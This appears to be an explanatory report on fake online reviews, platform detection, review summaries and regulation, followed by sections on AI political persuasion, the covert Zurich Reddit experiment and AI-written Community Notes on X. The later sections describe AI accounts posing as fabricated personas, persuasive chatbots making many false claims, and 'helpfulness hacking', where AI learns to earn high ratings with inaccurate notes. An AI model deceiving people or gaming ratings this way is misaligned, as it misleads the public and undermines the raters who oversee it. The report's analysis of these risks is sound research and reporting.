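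In this example, once lenient enforcement becomes best, the platform would earn more without a disclosure rule. Wu and colleagues find more generally that the rule is best for the platform only when the value of AI content and its cost savings are both moderate. The rule always makes AI use more visible, but it lowers creators' total profit.

The case for leniency also depends on a poor detector. If k is the fraction of value that survives when viewers learn of hidden AI use, full deterrence stops being best once AI content is worth more than

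(1 − kβ) / (1 − β)

With k at 0.8, this is 1.3 for a detector that is right 60% of the time and 4.8 for one that is right 95% of the time. Commercial text detectors are now right much more than 60% of the time, so a platform that polices text may have reason to enforce such a rule for longer than the example suggests.

Two other assumptions make lax enforcement look better than it probably is. In the model, viewers lower their opinion only of content labeled as AI, but on Amazon suspicion also spreads to honest products. The model also assumes that if the detector wrongly flags someone's human work, they can appeal successfully at no cost, so false positives do no harm.

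The model fits honest reviews written with a chatbot better than it fits fakes, because a review is valuable to a shopper only if it is true, while a funny video is worth watching whoever made it. A platform that judged reviews by clicks or sales could count a convincing fake as valuable content and conclude that better detection was bad for business.

### Paying for human work instead

Chaimanowong proposes that platforms encourage human work by paying for it, without trying to detect AI. In this model, AI content isn't worse than human content of the same kind, but AI produces too much of some kinds and too little of others. For example, if AI makes mostly pictures of golden retrievers, people who want to see whippets will find few pictures. A whippet picture therefore earns more, and the platform can add a bonus for anything that earns more than a set amount. The bonus goes mostly to subjects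 that AI produces too little of, where creators have the best reason to do the work themselves.

In a simulation with a poorly trained AI model, the results per consumer were:

| Bonus scheme | Platform's revenue | Profit after paying bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| For content that earns at least 0.110 | 0.862 | 0.806 |
| For content that earns at least 0.105 | 0.877 | 0.789 |

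The narrower scheme raised profit by about 3%. The broader one brought in more revenue, but its bonuses cost too much. In a separate example with an AI model that came closer to matching what people wanted, the platform did best by paying nothing and letting everyone use AI.

Bonuses helped more when Chaimanowong ran the simulation for ten rounds and retrained the AI on the platform's own content each time. Without bonuses, the content drifted towards a middle ground that few people wanted. The broader scheme did best, with total profit over the ten rounds about 8% higher than with no bonuses.

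This could work for pictures but would be risky for reviews. A bonus for reviews that attract votes or lead to sales would reward persuasive fakes as much as useful honest reviews, and sellers could buy votes. A review platform would need to base the bonus on something harder to fake than popularity, such as whether buyers later returned the product.

### Fakes in the platform's own summaries

A platform can also amplify the fakes it fails to remove. Amazon began showing AI-generated summaries of reviews in August 2023. According to *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026), software first picks out keywords that many reviews mention, such as "quality" or "easy to use", then checks whether the reviews that mention each keyword are positive or negative about it. A small language model turns the results into a paragraph.

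Reviews that mention none of the keywords don't affect the summary. This favours fakes, because people who haven't used a product tend to praise it in general terms, while real customers mention many different details. Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews were longer, more positive and more alike than honest ones, which makes them more likely to contain the keywords.

Suppose a kettle has 100 reviews, and 20 of them are fakes that praise its "quality". If only 20 of the 80 honest reviews mention quality, and half of those complain about it, the summary will draw on 40 reviews for its description of quality, 30 of them positive. The fakes are a fifth of the reviews behind the star rating but half of those that mention quality, and they raise the share of positive comments about it from 50% to 75%.

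Zhai and Ching couldn't tell which products had fake reviews, so they used three indirect measures. They assumed that products sold by Amazon itself had few fake reviews, used credibility grades from the review-checking service RateBud, and included products that earlier researchers had linked to fake reviews. Products more likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries, even among products with similar ratings. The pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more to buy.

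After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products more likely to have fake reviews improved by around 20% relative to other products, while those of products sold by Amazon worsened by around 10%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the summaries themselves. The products Amazon sells differ from other sellers' in many ways, and something else could have changed their sales at about the same time. RateBud's grades may also depend partly on how positive or repetitive the reviews are, which would make some of the results circular.

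Still, the proposed mechanism is plausible, and a more accurate language model wouldn't fix it, because a model better at finding common themes would find the fakers' themes too. Amazon could give less weight to reviews from suspicious accounts, or count several near-identical comments as one. It could do this even when the evidence was too weak to justify deleting a review, since leaving an honest review out of a summary harms its author much less than deleting it.

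## 2024 to 2026: fines, binding promises and public exposure of fakes

Regulators can give platforms a reason to remove fake reviews even when quiet removal slightly lowers revenue, as it did in the Amazon simulations. They can fine platforms that leave fakes up, or punish sellers that buy them, which leaves fewer for platforms to find. The American rule mainly targets sellers, while British law also puts duties on platforms.

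### What the American rule bans

The FTC's rule took effect in October 2024. Besides reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, it bans:

- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative
- undisclosed reviews by a business's own officers and managers
- supposedly independent review sites that belong to a business they cover
- groundless threats against reviewers, and hiding bad reviews while claiming to show them all
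- buying and selling fake followers, likes and views

The ban on paying for a particular opinion matters most for refunded purchases. A seller who refunds a kettle on the condition that the buyer praises it breaks the rule, even if the condition is only implied. The review itself might not misrepresent anything, since the buyer is a real customer who owns the kettle and may like it. Star ratings without text also count as reviews.

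The rule covers AI-written fakes but doesn't ban customers from using a chatbot to write honest reviews.

A business that buys fake reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were fake. Platforms are largely exempt, because this part of the rule doesn't apply to a company that merely hosts reviews. The ban on hiding bad reviews covers only businesses that sell the products or services being reviewed, so it applies to an online shop but not to Yelp's restaurant pages. The FTC also proposed banning the reuse of one product's reviews for a substantially different product, but dropped this from the final rule.

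The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The FTC can seek it only from knowing violators, as NutraIngredients reported. If a fake earns the seller a profit of g and the fine is F, the fine removes the expected profit when

chance of being fined > g / F

The seller of the $30 kettle that costs $8 to make earned about $19.60 per fake review when each one brought in two extra sales. If each fake review counted as one violation and drew the full fine, a roughly 1 in 2,700 chance of being fined would make faking unprofitable. But actual penalties may be far below the maximum, and the FTC would struggle to collect from many overseas sellers.

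### Two years of enforcement

By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false claims of how much customers could earn, but the company had also allegedly used testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for it.

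That month the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves had prompted the letters, according to the law firm KJK (2026). In one example, a company paid employees to get five-star reviews from their friends and family.

On the same day, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tools included a review generator. According to DLA Piper, the FTC had originally alleged that the tool added important details that users hadn't supplied, and that one user had generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. But the FTC hadn't alleged that any of the reviews appeared online. Its new leadership decided that Rytr hadn't broken the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. The FTC can still pursue a business that posts such reviews, but it has shown little interest in holding the toolmaker responsible.

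Enforcement picked up in 2026. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes two cases:

- In April, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly makes children and teenagers taller. They had allegedly rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post fakes.
- In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which had allegedly advertised repair businesses that didn't exist and posted five-star reviews of them.

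In October the FTC (2026) announced a suit over a government impersonation scheme that also allegedly involved fake reviews.

In the largest recent case involving reviews, the fashion retailer Shein agreed in November to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that it hid genuine complaints. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), its system allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews automatically if they contained certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from people who had returned items.

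An online shop can therefore inflate its ratings without any fake reviews. Suppose that 70 of 100 honest reviews give five stars and 30 give one star, for an average of 3.8. If the shop hides half of the one-star reviews, the average rises to about 4.3.

Shein's $100 million settlement also covers late deliveries, poor customer service and claims about suppliers and cotton, so the amount doesn't show what hiding reviews costs. Shein told the Associated Press that the agreement isn't an admission of liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

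The FTC can also act against a review platform for its own misleading claims, even when the rule doesn't apply. It accused Sitejabber of presenting ratings from people who hadn't yet received their purchases as ordinary customer reviews. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, one business would have averaged only 2.19 stars without these ratings. The proposed order bars Sitejabber from making such claims but doesn't require it to pay anything.

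### Britain puts the duty on platforms

In April 2025 Britain banned fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive. The ban covers anyone who submits or commissions them, including influencers, marketing companies and individuals acting for a business, according to CMS's *No more faux five-stars*.

The same law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, requires publishers of reviews to take "such reasonable and proportionate steps as are necessary" to keep fakes off their sites. Travers Smith's *Preventing fake reviews* lists online marketplaces, search services, social media and specialist review sites among these publishers. The CMA can fine a company up to £300,000 or 10% of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

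The maximum fine, 10% of global revenue, could easily outweigh the revenue a platform loses by quietly removing fakes. Suppose a platform earns a tenth of its revenue in Britain and would lose 0.8% of that British revenue by removing fakes, the loss one simulation estimated for Amazon. The loss would be 0.08% of its global revenue, so removal would be cheaper if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were more than 1 in 125. For Trustpilot, 10% of 2025 revenue would be about $26 million.

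The threat is weaker if nobody knows how much filtering the law requires. According to National Law Review, publishers must have a clear policy and assess the risk of fakes, but the CMA accepts that suitable measures vary by publisher. The platform also knows far more than the CMA about what its filter could catch. If the platform says that removing another tenth of the fakes would mean deleting thousands of honest reviews, the CMA would need the platform's own data to check.

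The CMA gave businesses three months to adjust and then inspected review sites. It looked at more than 100 publishers and sent advisory letters to 54, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Of those 54, 90% made changes, but a company can change its policy page without removing any more fakes.

### What Google and Amazon promised

The CMA had already been investigating Google and Amazon under older law. In January 2025 Google promised to improve its processes for tackling fake reviews and to sanction businesses that benefit from them. The sanctions include public warnings on the profiles of British businesses Google catches.

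Amazon made its own commitments that June. According to Mondaq, the CMA had been concerned that Amazon wasn't doing enough to detect and remove fakes, act on suspicious patterns or punish the people involved. A study by He and colleagues had found the same lack of punishment in 2019 and 2020. Amazon's promises also cover sellers that reuse reviews of a different product, a practice the FTC had left out of its rule.

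These promises are legally binding, so the CMA can take either company to court for breaking them. Sanctions could make up for slow removal, but a promise of better processes is hard to enforce unless the CMA can measure how many fakes remain.

### European rules and AI labels

Since 2022, EU law has required businesses that show consumer reviews to explain whether and how they check that reviewers are real customers. It also bans commissioning fake reviews. National authorities enforce these rules. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). The fine is less than 2% of Trustpilot's 2025 revenue. The company disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

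The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output with something software can detect, such as a watermark. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but lawmakers agreed to give more time to systems already on the market.

The marks will probably be of limited use against fake reviews, because fakers can leave them out by running a model themselves. AI that helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote is exempt, so some honest reviews polished by a chatbot may carry no mark.

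The Act also requires some publishers to disclose AI-written text, but only when the text is meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. This is unlikely to cover an ordinary product review.

### Trustpilot's 7.8 million fakes

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). In 2021 it identified 2.7 million of the 46.7 million reviews it received as fake, or about 6%, as Mumbrella's *Trustpilot releases new report on how to guard against fake reviews* reported. The share was 7.4% in 2024. From 2024 to 2025, removals rose by 73%, while submissions rose by about 15%.

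Trustpilot has explained its figures in different ways. In its 2024 report, it emphasised better technology. SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* describes new generative AI tools for analysing reviews, and TechInformed reported that automatic removals had risen by 53% since 2023. With the 2025 figures, published in full in November 2026, Trustpilot stressed that "bad actors" were using AI to fake more reviews.

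Trustpilot's active public warnings on businesses rose by only 20% in 2025, to 10,338. If cheating had spread to many more businesses, the number might have risen more. The same businesses could have bought more fakes each, or Trustpilot could have been slower to issue warnings than to delete reviews.

Other platforms count different things:

- **Yelp** removed the same share as Trustpilot in 2025, but its removals include reviews that broke other rules.
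- **Google** said it blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews in 2024 for breaking its rules, most of them before anyone saw them. Its users posted over a billion Maps reviews in 2025, according to Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*.
- **Amazon** said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fakes in 2024. Without the number submitted, this can't be turned into a share.
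- **Tripadvisor** reported removing about 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024.

Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, describes an outside analysis of 2.7 million reviews that gives a very different picture of Google. The percentage excludes reviews that Google blocked before publication or deleted after the first week, and it may include some that reviewers removed themselves. A low figure could mean that Google catches most fakes early or that it misses them.

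The analysis also found that reviews naming staff disappeared at almost exactly the same rate as others, despite a rule Google had introduced in April. Google may rarely enforce the rule, or it may enforce it before publication, where outsiders can't see.

### One removal count, three explanations

Suppose that a platform receives 100,000 reviews a year. Last year 12,000 were fake and it caught half of them, so it announced that it had removed 6%. This year it announces 11%. Any of these changes could be responsible:

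| What changed | Fakes submitted | Fakes removed | Honest reviews removed | Fake share of published reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 12,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 6.4% |
| More faking | 22,000 | 11,000 | 0 | 12.4% |
| Better detection | 12,000 | 11,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Wider definition | 12,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 6.7% |

In the last row, the platform now counts honest reviews as fake if they were written with a chatbot. A detector that wrongly flagged 5,000 honest reviews would produce the same numbers. The platform would announce the same 11% in every case, although shoppers are much better off if detection has improved and much worse off if faking has increased.

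An outside auditor would need random samples of published and removed reviews, along with the private records behind them. A sample of 1,000 published reviews would be enough to distinguish these cases. If 6% of published reviews were fake, the estimate would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true share, provided the auditor could classify each review correctly.

That is the hard part, because a refunded review looks genuine even to someone with the purchase record. The auditor could contact some reviewers, but paid ones might lie. Planted fakes would help, especially if they came from the brokers and refund groups that sellers use. The sample of removed reviews would show how many honest ones the platform had deleted. The auditor would also need to apply the same definition every year and record how long each fake stayed up.

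Trustpilot has a growing commercial reason to convince outsiders that its reviews are reliable. In a Trustpilot-commissioned study of 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands, the answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as the next review site, Business Quarter reports. Citations don't necessarily lead to sales, and Trustpilot chose to publish this research with its own report. But if people increasingly get shopping advice from chatbots, a platform with a bad reputation could lose influence well beyond its own site.

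### Showing shoppers the fakes

Platforms usually delete fake reviews, which hides the evidence that their filters work. *A Tangled Web* (Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith, 2020), which used randomised experiments and data from Yelp, found that people trusted a review site more when it displayed fraudulent reviews alongside genuine ones than when it removed them.

This suggests that shoppers could notice removals if platforms exposed the fakes instead of quietly deleting them. A platform can show fakes without letting them influence the rating if it marks them clearly and leaves them out of the average. But readers in the study didn't make good use of what the fraudulent reviews said. The researchers therefore suggested summarising the evidence in a trust score, so that shoppers wouldn't have to interpret each fake.

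Yelp lets visitors read the reviews it filters out, and since 2012 it has also placed consumer alerts on the pages of businesses it catches trying to buy reviews. Shoppers learn more from an alert than from a filtered review, because the alert identifies a business that cheated.

Exposure can hurt the business as well. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (October 2026) reported on a George Mason University study suggesting that fake praise can damage a business's reputation and reduce consumers' trust in it. This is consistent with the evidence that fake reviews raise sales on Amazon, because a seller can profit until the platform exposes it or disappointed customers complain.

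A public warning can deter a seller even if it comes late. Fifty fakes that each earned the kettle's seller $19.60 would bring in $980. Each ordinary sale earns $17.50, so a warning that led to 56 fewer sales would cancel that profit, even if Amazon had taken months to find the fakes. A warning could also deter a seller in a country where no regulator could collect a fine. The seller might avoid the warning by selling the same kettle under a new name, but it would lose its old reviews.

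Warnings don't always stop a business from looking excellent to shoppers who notice only its stars. Which? found a business that had a score of 4.9 stars from 974 reviews despite a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour. People who had never reviewed anything else had left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot could have hidden the score until it had investigated those reviews.

### When warnings spread distrust

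Shoppers who see many warnings may conclude that most sellers cheat. Whether they then trust the other sellers less depends on how many of the cheats they think the platform has exposed. If they believe that a share π of sellers buy fakes, and that the platform warns about a share r of those and never about an honest seller, the chance that a seller without a warning cheated is

π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

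In the survey by Gandhi and colleagues, people guessed that 31% of Amazon's products had sellers who bought fakes. The table starts from that figure and shows what might happen if the warnings raised it to 50%:

| Share of sellers believed to cheat | Share of cheats believed to be exposed | Suspicion of a seller without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0% | 31% |
| 31% | 60% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 47% |
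| 50% | 60% | 29% |

If shoppers came to believe that half of all sellers cheat, warnings would make sellers without one look more trustworthy than before only if shoppers also thought the platform had exposed at least 55% of the cheats. A few warnings with no evidence about the other sellers could therefore hurt honest sellers more than help them. An independent audit showing that the platform catches most cheats would make the same warnings much more reassuring.

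A false warning would also do more damage than the wrongful deletion of an honest review, because it could drive away many of the business's customers. Someone could even buy clumsy fake praise for a competitor to trigger a warning. A platform should therefore require stronger evidence for a warning than for a deletion, such as a recorded offer to pay for reviews, and give the business a chance to respond first.

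## 2025 and 2026: whether the lessons hold for AI persuasion at large scale

The language models that write product reviews can also argue about politics, and researchers have measured the effects of their political arguments more thoroughly. None of the experiments on AI-written reviews recorded purchases, but researchers studying political persuasion ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot.

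### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment groups then discussed the statement with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

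Compared with a control group, the average version of the chatbot shifted opinions by 9.4 points. Some changes to the chatbot mattered much more than others:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
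| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the participant's opinion, and used its predictions to pick replies. This made a small downloadable model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need access to the best models.

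About 81% of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate. But the most persuasive combination of methods, which shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, produced about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate. That left six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. Chatbots that make more claims appear to get more of them wrong, but the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive.

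People are harder to persuade about candidates they already know. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, probably because few people had firm opinions about it.

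Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump. David Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

### Fast talkers whose effect fades

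*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared chatbots with skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The chatbots still shifted opinions 4.6 points further.

The chatbots' advantage over the debaters seems to be speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced nearly 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

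Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a chatbot raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A fading effect matters less to a seller or a fraudster, who needs to persuade someone only once, than to a political campaign that must keep its supporters until election day.

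Campaigns also have to get people to talk to the chatbot, so a less persuasive message can have a larger total effect if it reaches people who did not choose to have that conversation. If 1% of voters had a conversation that shifted their opinions by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.13 points, and perhaps 0.02 points several months later. A social media post that moved its readers by only half a point would have a larger immediate effect if a third of voters read it.

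### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that the researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them.

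Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. By this measure, the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to a draft of the study described in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. iAfrica reported that, according to the draft, no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments.

This is suggestive evidence from a real forum, but it has serious limits. The researchers decided not to publish the study, so outsiders can't check the comparison with human comments. According to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025), they replied to more than a thousand discussions but analysed fewer than 500. The discussions they left out might have given a different result. People who post on this forum have also asked others to change their views, and a delta doesn't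 show whether the change lasts.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the bots also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas for invented experiences, like those in fake reviews, rather than for good arguments.

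The researchers defended the experiment as a way to understand and prevent manipulation. Their university's ethics committee had approved it. The forum's moderators complained that nobody had asked them or the users for consent, and Reddit made formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval but said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators also opposed publication because they feared it would encourage more such experiments.

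Hackenburg and colleagues noted in their 2026 study that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Covert operators don't seek ethics approval for their plans.

### What a fake account costs

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracked the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

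The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

An earlier study found a network of 1,140 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that used AI to hold automated conversations. At about 10 cents each, the average price for X, the codes for that many accounts would cost $114. Some codes don't work, and when the Cambridge researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes succeeded only 21% of the time. But even if the operator needed five codes for each account, they would cost only $570. The operator would also have to pay for the AI and replace any accounts that X removed.

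The code needed to open an Amazon account costs about 12 cents, a tiny part of the roughly $15.40 that a seller spends on a verified fake review of a $30 kettle. Most of the rest comes from having to buy the kettle, and a political post requires no purchase.

In the month before national elections, the price of a code rose an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Users of those apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so an influence operation needs local numbers. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where someone can use a Russian account to post about an American election. The price rises suggest more demand, but they don't show who was buying.

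### AI-written notes on X

AI can also help correct false claims. On X, volunteers write short Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes too, although people still decide which ones appear.

By mid-2026, AI was writing most of X's Community Notes. At first, a few AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself, its developers report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues,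 2026). In February 2026, X also began having its chatbot, Grok, draft notes that volunteers then improve, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

X makes AI writers earn the right to publish. At least 95% of the web links in a new writer's last 50 notes have to work, for example. After that, the number of notes it can write each day depends on its record:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

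The hit rate leaves out notes that too few people have rated. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can write 500. The average human writer's hit rate is only about 1.4%.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 18.0% of AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 became public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But X sends AI writers posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human ones. Part of the AI writers' overall lead therefore probably comes from the posts they work on.

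In that experiment, X let the AI program see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later than human notes and got fewer ratings. However, on a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. That preference is about as small as readers' preference for AI prose in blind comparisons, but these raters could see which notes came from AI.

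Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral tone, but they were more likely to call the notes unnecessary, often because the program had corrected a joke.

High ratings don't guarantee that a note is true. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI learns to write notes that people rate highly even if the notes are inaccurate. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful, so the model carries this risk. An earlier check found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers.

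### How these settings compare with reviews

The defences against fake reviews depend on several things that other kinds of persuasion may lack:

| | Product reviews | Posts by disguised accounts | AI-written Community Notes | Open conversation with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a purchase to verify? | Often | No | No, but there are sources to check | No |
| Is there a reusable account to trace? | Yes | Yes, but a new one is cheap | Yes, and its record limits its output | The operator is usually known |
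| Is there a sponsor to fine? | Usually the seller | Often hidden or abroad | The operator, if X identifies it | Yes, but persuasion is usually legal |
| Does anyone check the truth later? | Buyers try the product | Rarely | Raters check before publication | Rarely, because conversations are private |
| Does revenue depend on trust? | Partly | Weakly | Indirectly | Partly |

Disguised accounts come out worst. They can use the same tricks as fake reviewers, but platforms have fewer ways to stop them.

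### Political claims have no receipt

A platform can check that someone bought a kettle, but not that they sincerely believe immigration is too high, because no transaction would prove it. The definition of a fake review is also hard to apply to political opinions, which don't have to come from any particular experience. And someone with shaky English may use a chatbot to express a view that is entirely their own.

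A platform could verify people instead of purchases. If verification codes for X cost as much as the average code in Japan, 1,140 of them would cost about $5,600 instead of $114. That might deter a small-time fraudster, but it would hardly deter a government. Stricter identity checks would also put off honest people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents or abuse survivors like those the Zurich bots pretended to be.

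The Cambridge researchers suggest showing each account's country of origin, as X has begun to do. This would help readers recognise a foreign account that claims to be local, but many of the vendors also sell ways around it.

The public sources cited in Community Notes partly substitute for a receipt, because raters can check whether they support the note. Raters of a product review have no similar way to check a stranger's claim that a kettle's lid sticks. X's quotas would therefore work less well for reviews, since a seller's invented reviews could earn excellent ratings and so the right to post more.

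### Accounts are easier to trace than sponsors

Paid reviewers can be detected because the same people review products for many sellers. Disguised accounts can be detected too, if they post at the same times, share the same links or promote one another. Researchers found the 1,140 accounts on X, so at least some networks that use AI can be detected.

Careful operators can leave less evidence. The Zurich comments averaged about 15 a day, spread over dozens of accounts. A language model can give every account different wording, so a search for copied text won't find the accounts. Experienced Amazon reviewers are hard to replace, but a propagandist can buy a new account for a few cents. It will have no followers, but on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, readers may still consider a good argument from a newcomer.

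Platforms have evidence that the public can't see. Many of the cheapest verification codes for fake accounts come from virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. Codes from physical SIM cards cost more to supply and are harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, which supply the codes. The law could raise the price of fake accounts without anyone having to judge what they post.

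Finding the accounts doesn't always reveal who paid for them. A fake five-star review almost always benefits the seller of the product, but a political post might come from a party, a foreign government, an enthusiast or someone trying to make the other side look bad. Fake complaints on Trustpilot are similarly hard to trace. In the Zurich case, the moderators learned who was responsible because the researchers told them.

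Operators of AI note writers are easier to hold responsible, because each program needs an X account with a verified phone number and email address. But the R Street Institute found that the public often doesn't know who runs these programs, and it warns that a few high-volume operators could give the notes a consistent slant. Requiring agreement between opposing raters offers some protection, although it won't catch an error that both sides believe. X has published the code for its own writer, so outsiders can at least examine the program that writes half of the notes.

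### Who finds out, and who gets hurt

People who buy a bad kettle soon find out, and their one-star reviews warn other shoppers. Politics has no equivalent, because someone who votes for a candidate based on a false claim never sees how the other candidate would have governed. Fact-checkers can test a claim about crime statistics, but not a story an anonymous account posts about being a victim of crime.

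The harm also falls on different people. A shopper who gets a bad kettle is the platform's customer and can shop elsewhere. Someone who believes a false story may stay happy with it, but if the story changes an election or discourages vaccination, it also affects people who have never used the platform, and the platform loses nothing when they suffer.

This greatly weakens the link between trust and revenue that gives Amazon some reason to remove fakes. Even if a social media company's users noticed every falsehood that hurt them, the company would still have too little reason to act, because many of the people harmed aren't its users.

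### How advertising pays for false posts

A platform that sells advertising by the view earns as much from a false post as from a true one with the same number of views. Advertisers usually buy access to an audience, and software decides where each advertisement appears, so a company can help pay for a falsehood without seeing it. If the platform shares this income with the people who post, whoever made up the story also gets some of it. Fake accounts can attract this money too. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the Cambridge research, says that bots can work by "generating controversy to harvest clicks".

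Corrections often come too late to change this much. Notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, a note reduced later reposts by 46%. If all other engagement fell by the same amount, a false post with a note would keep

0.80 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.91

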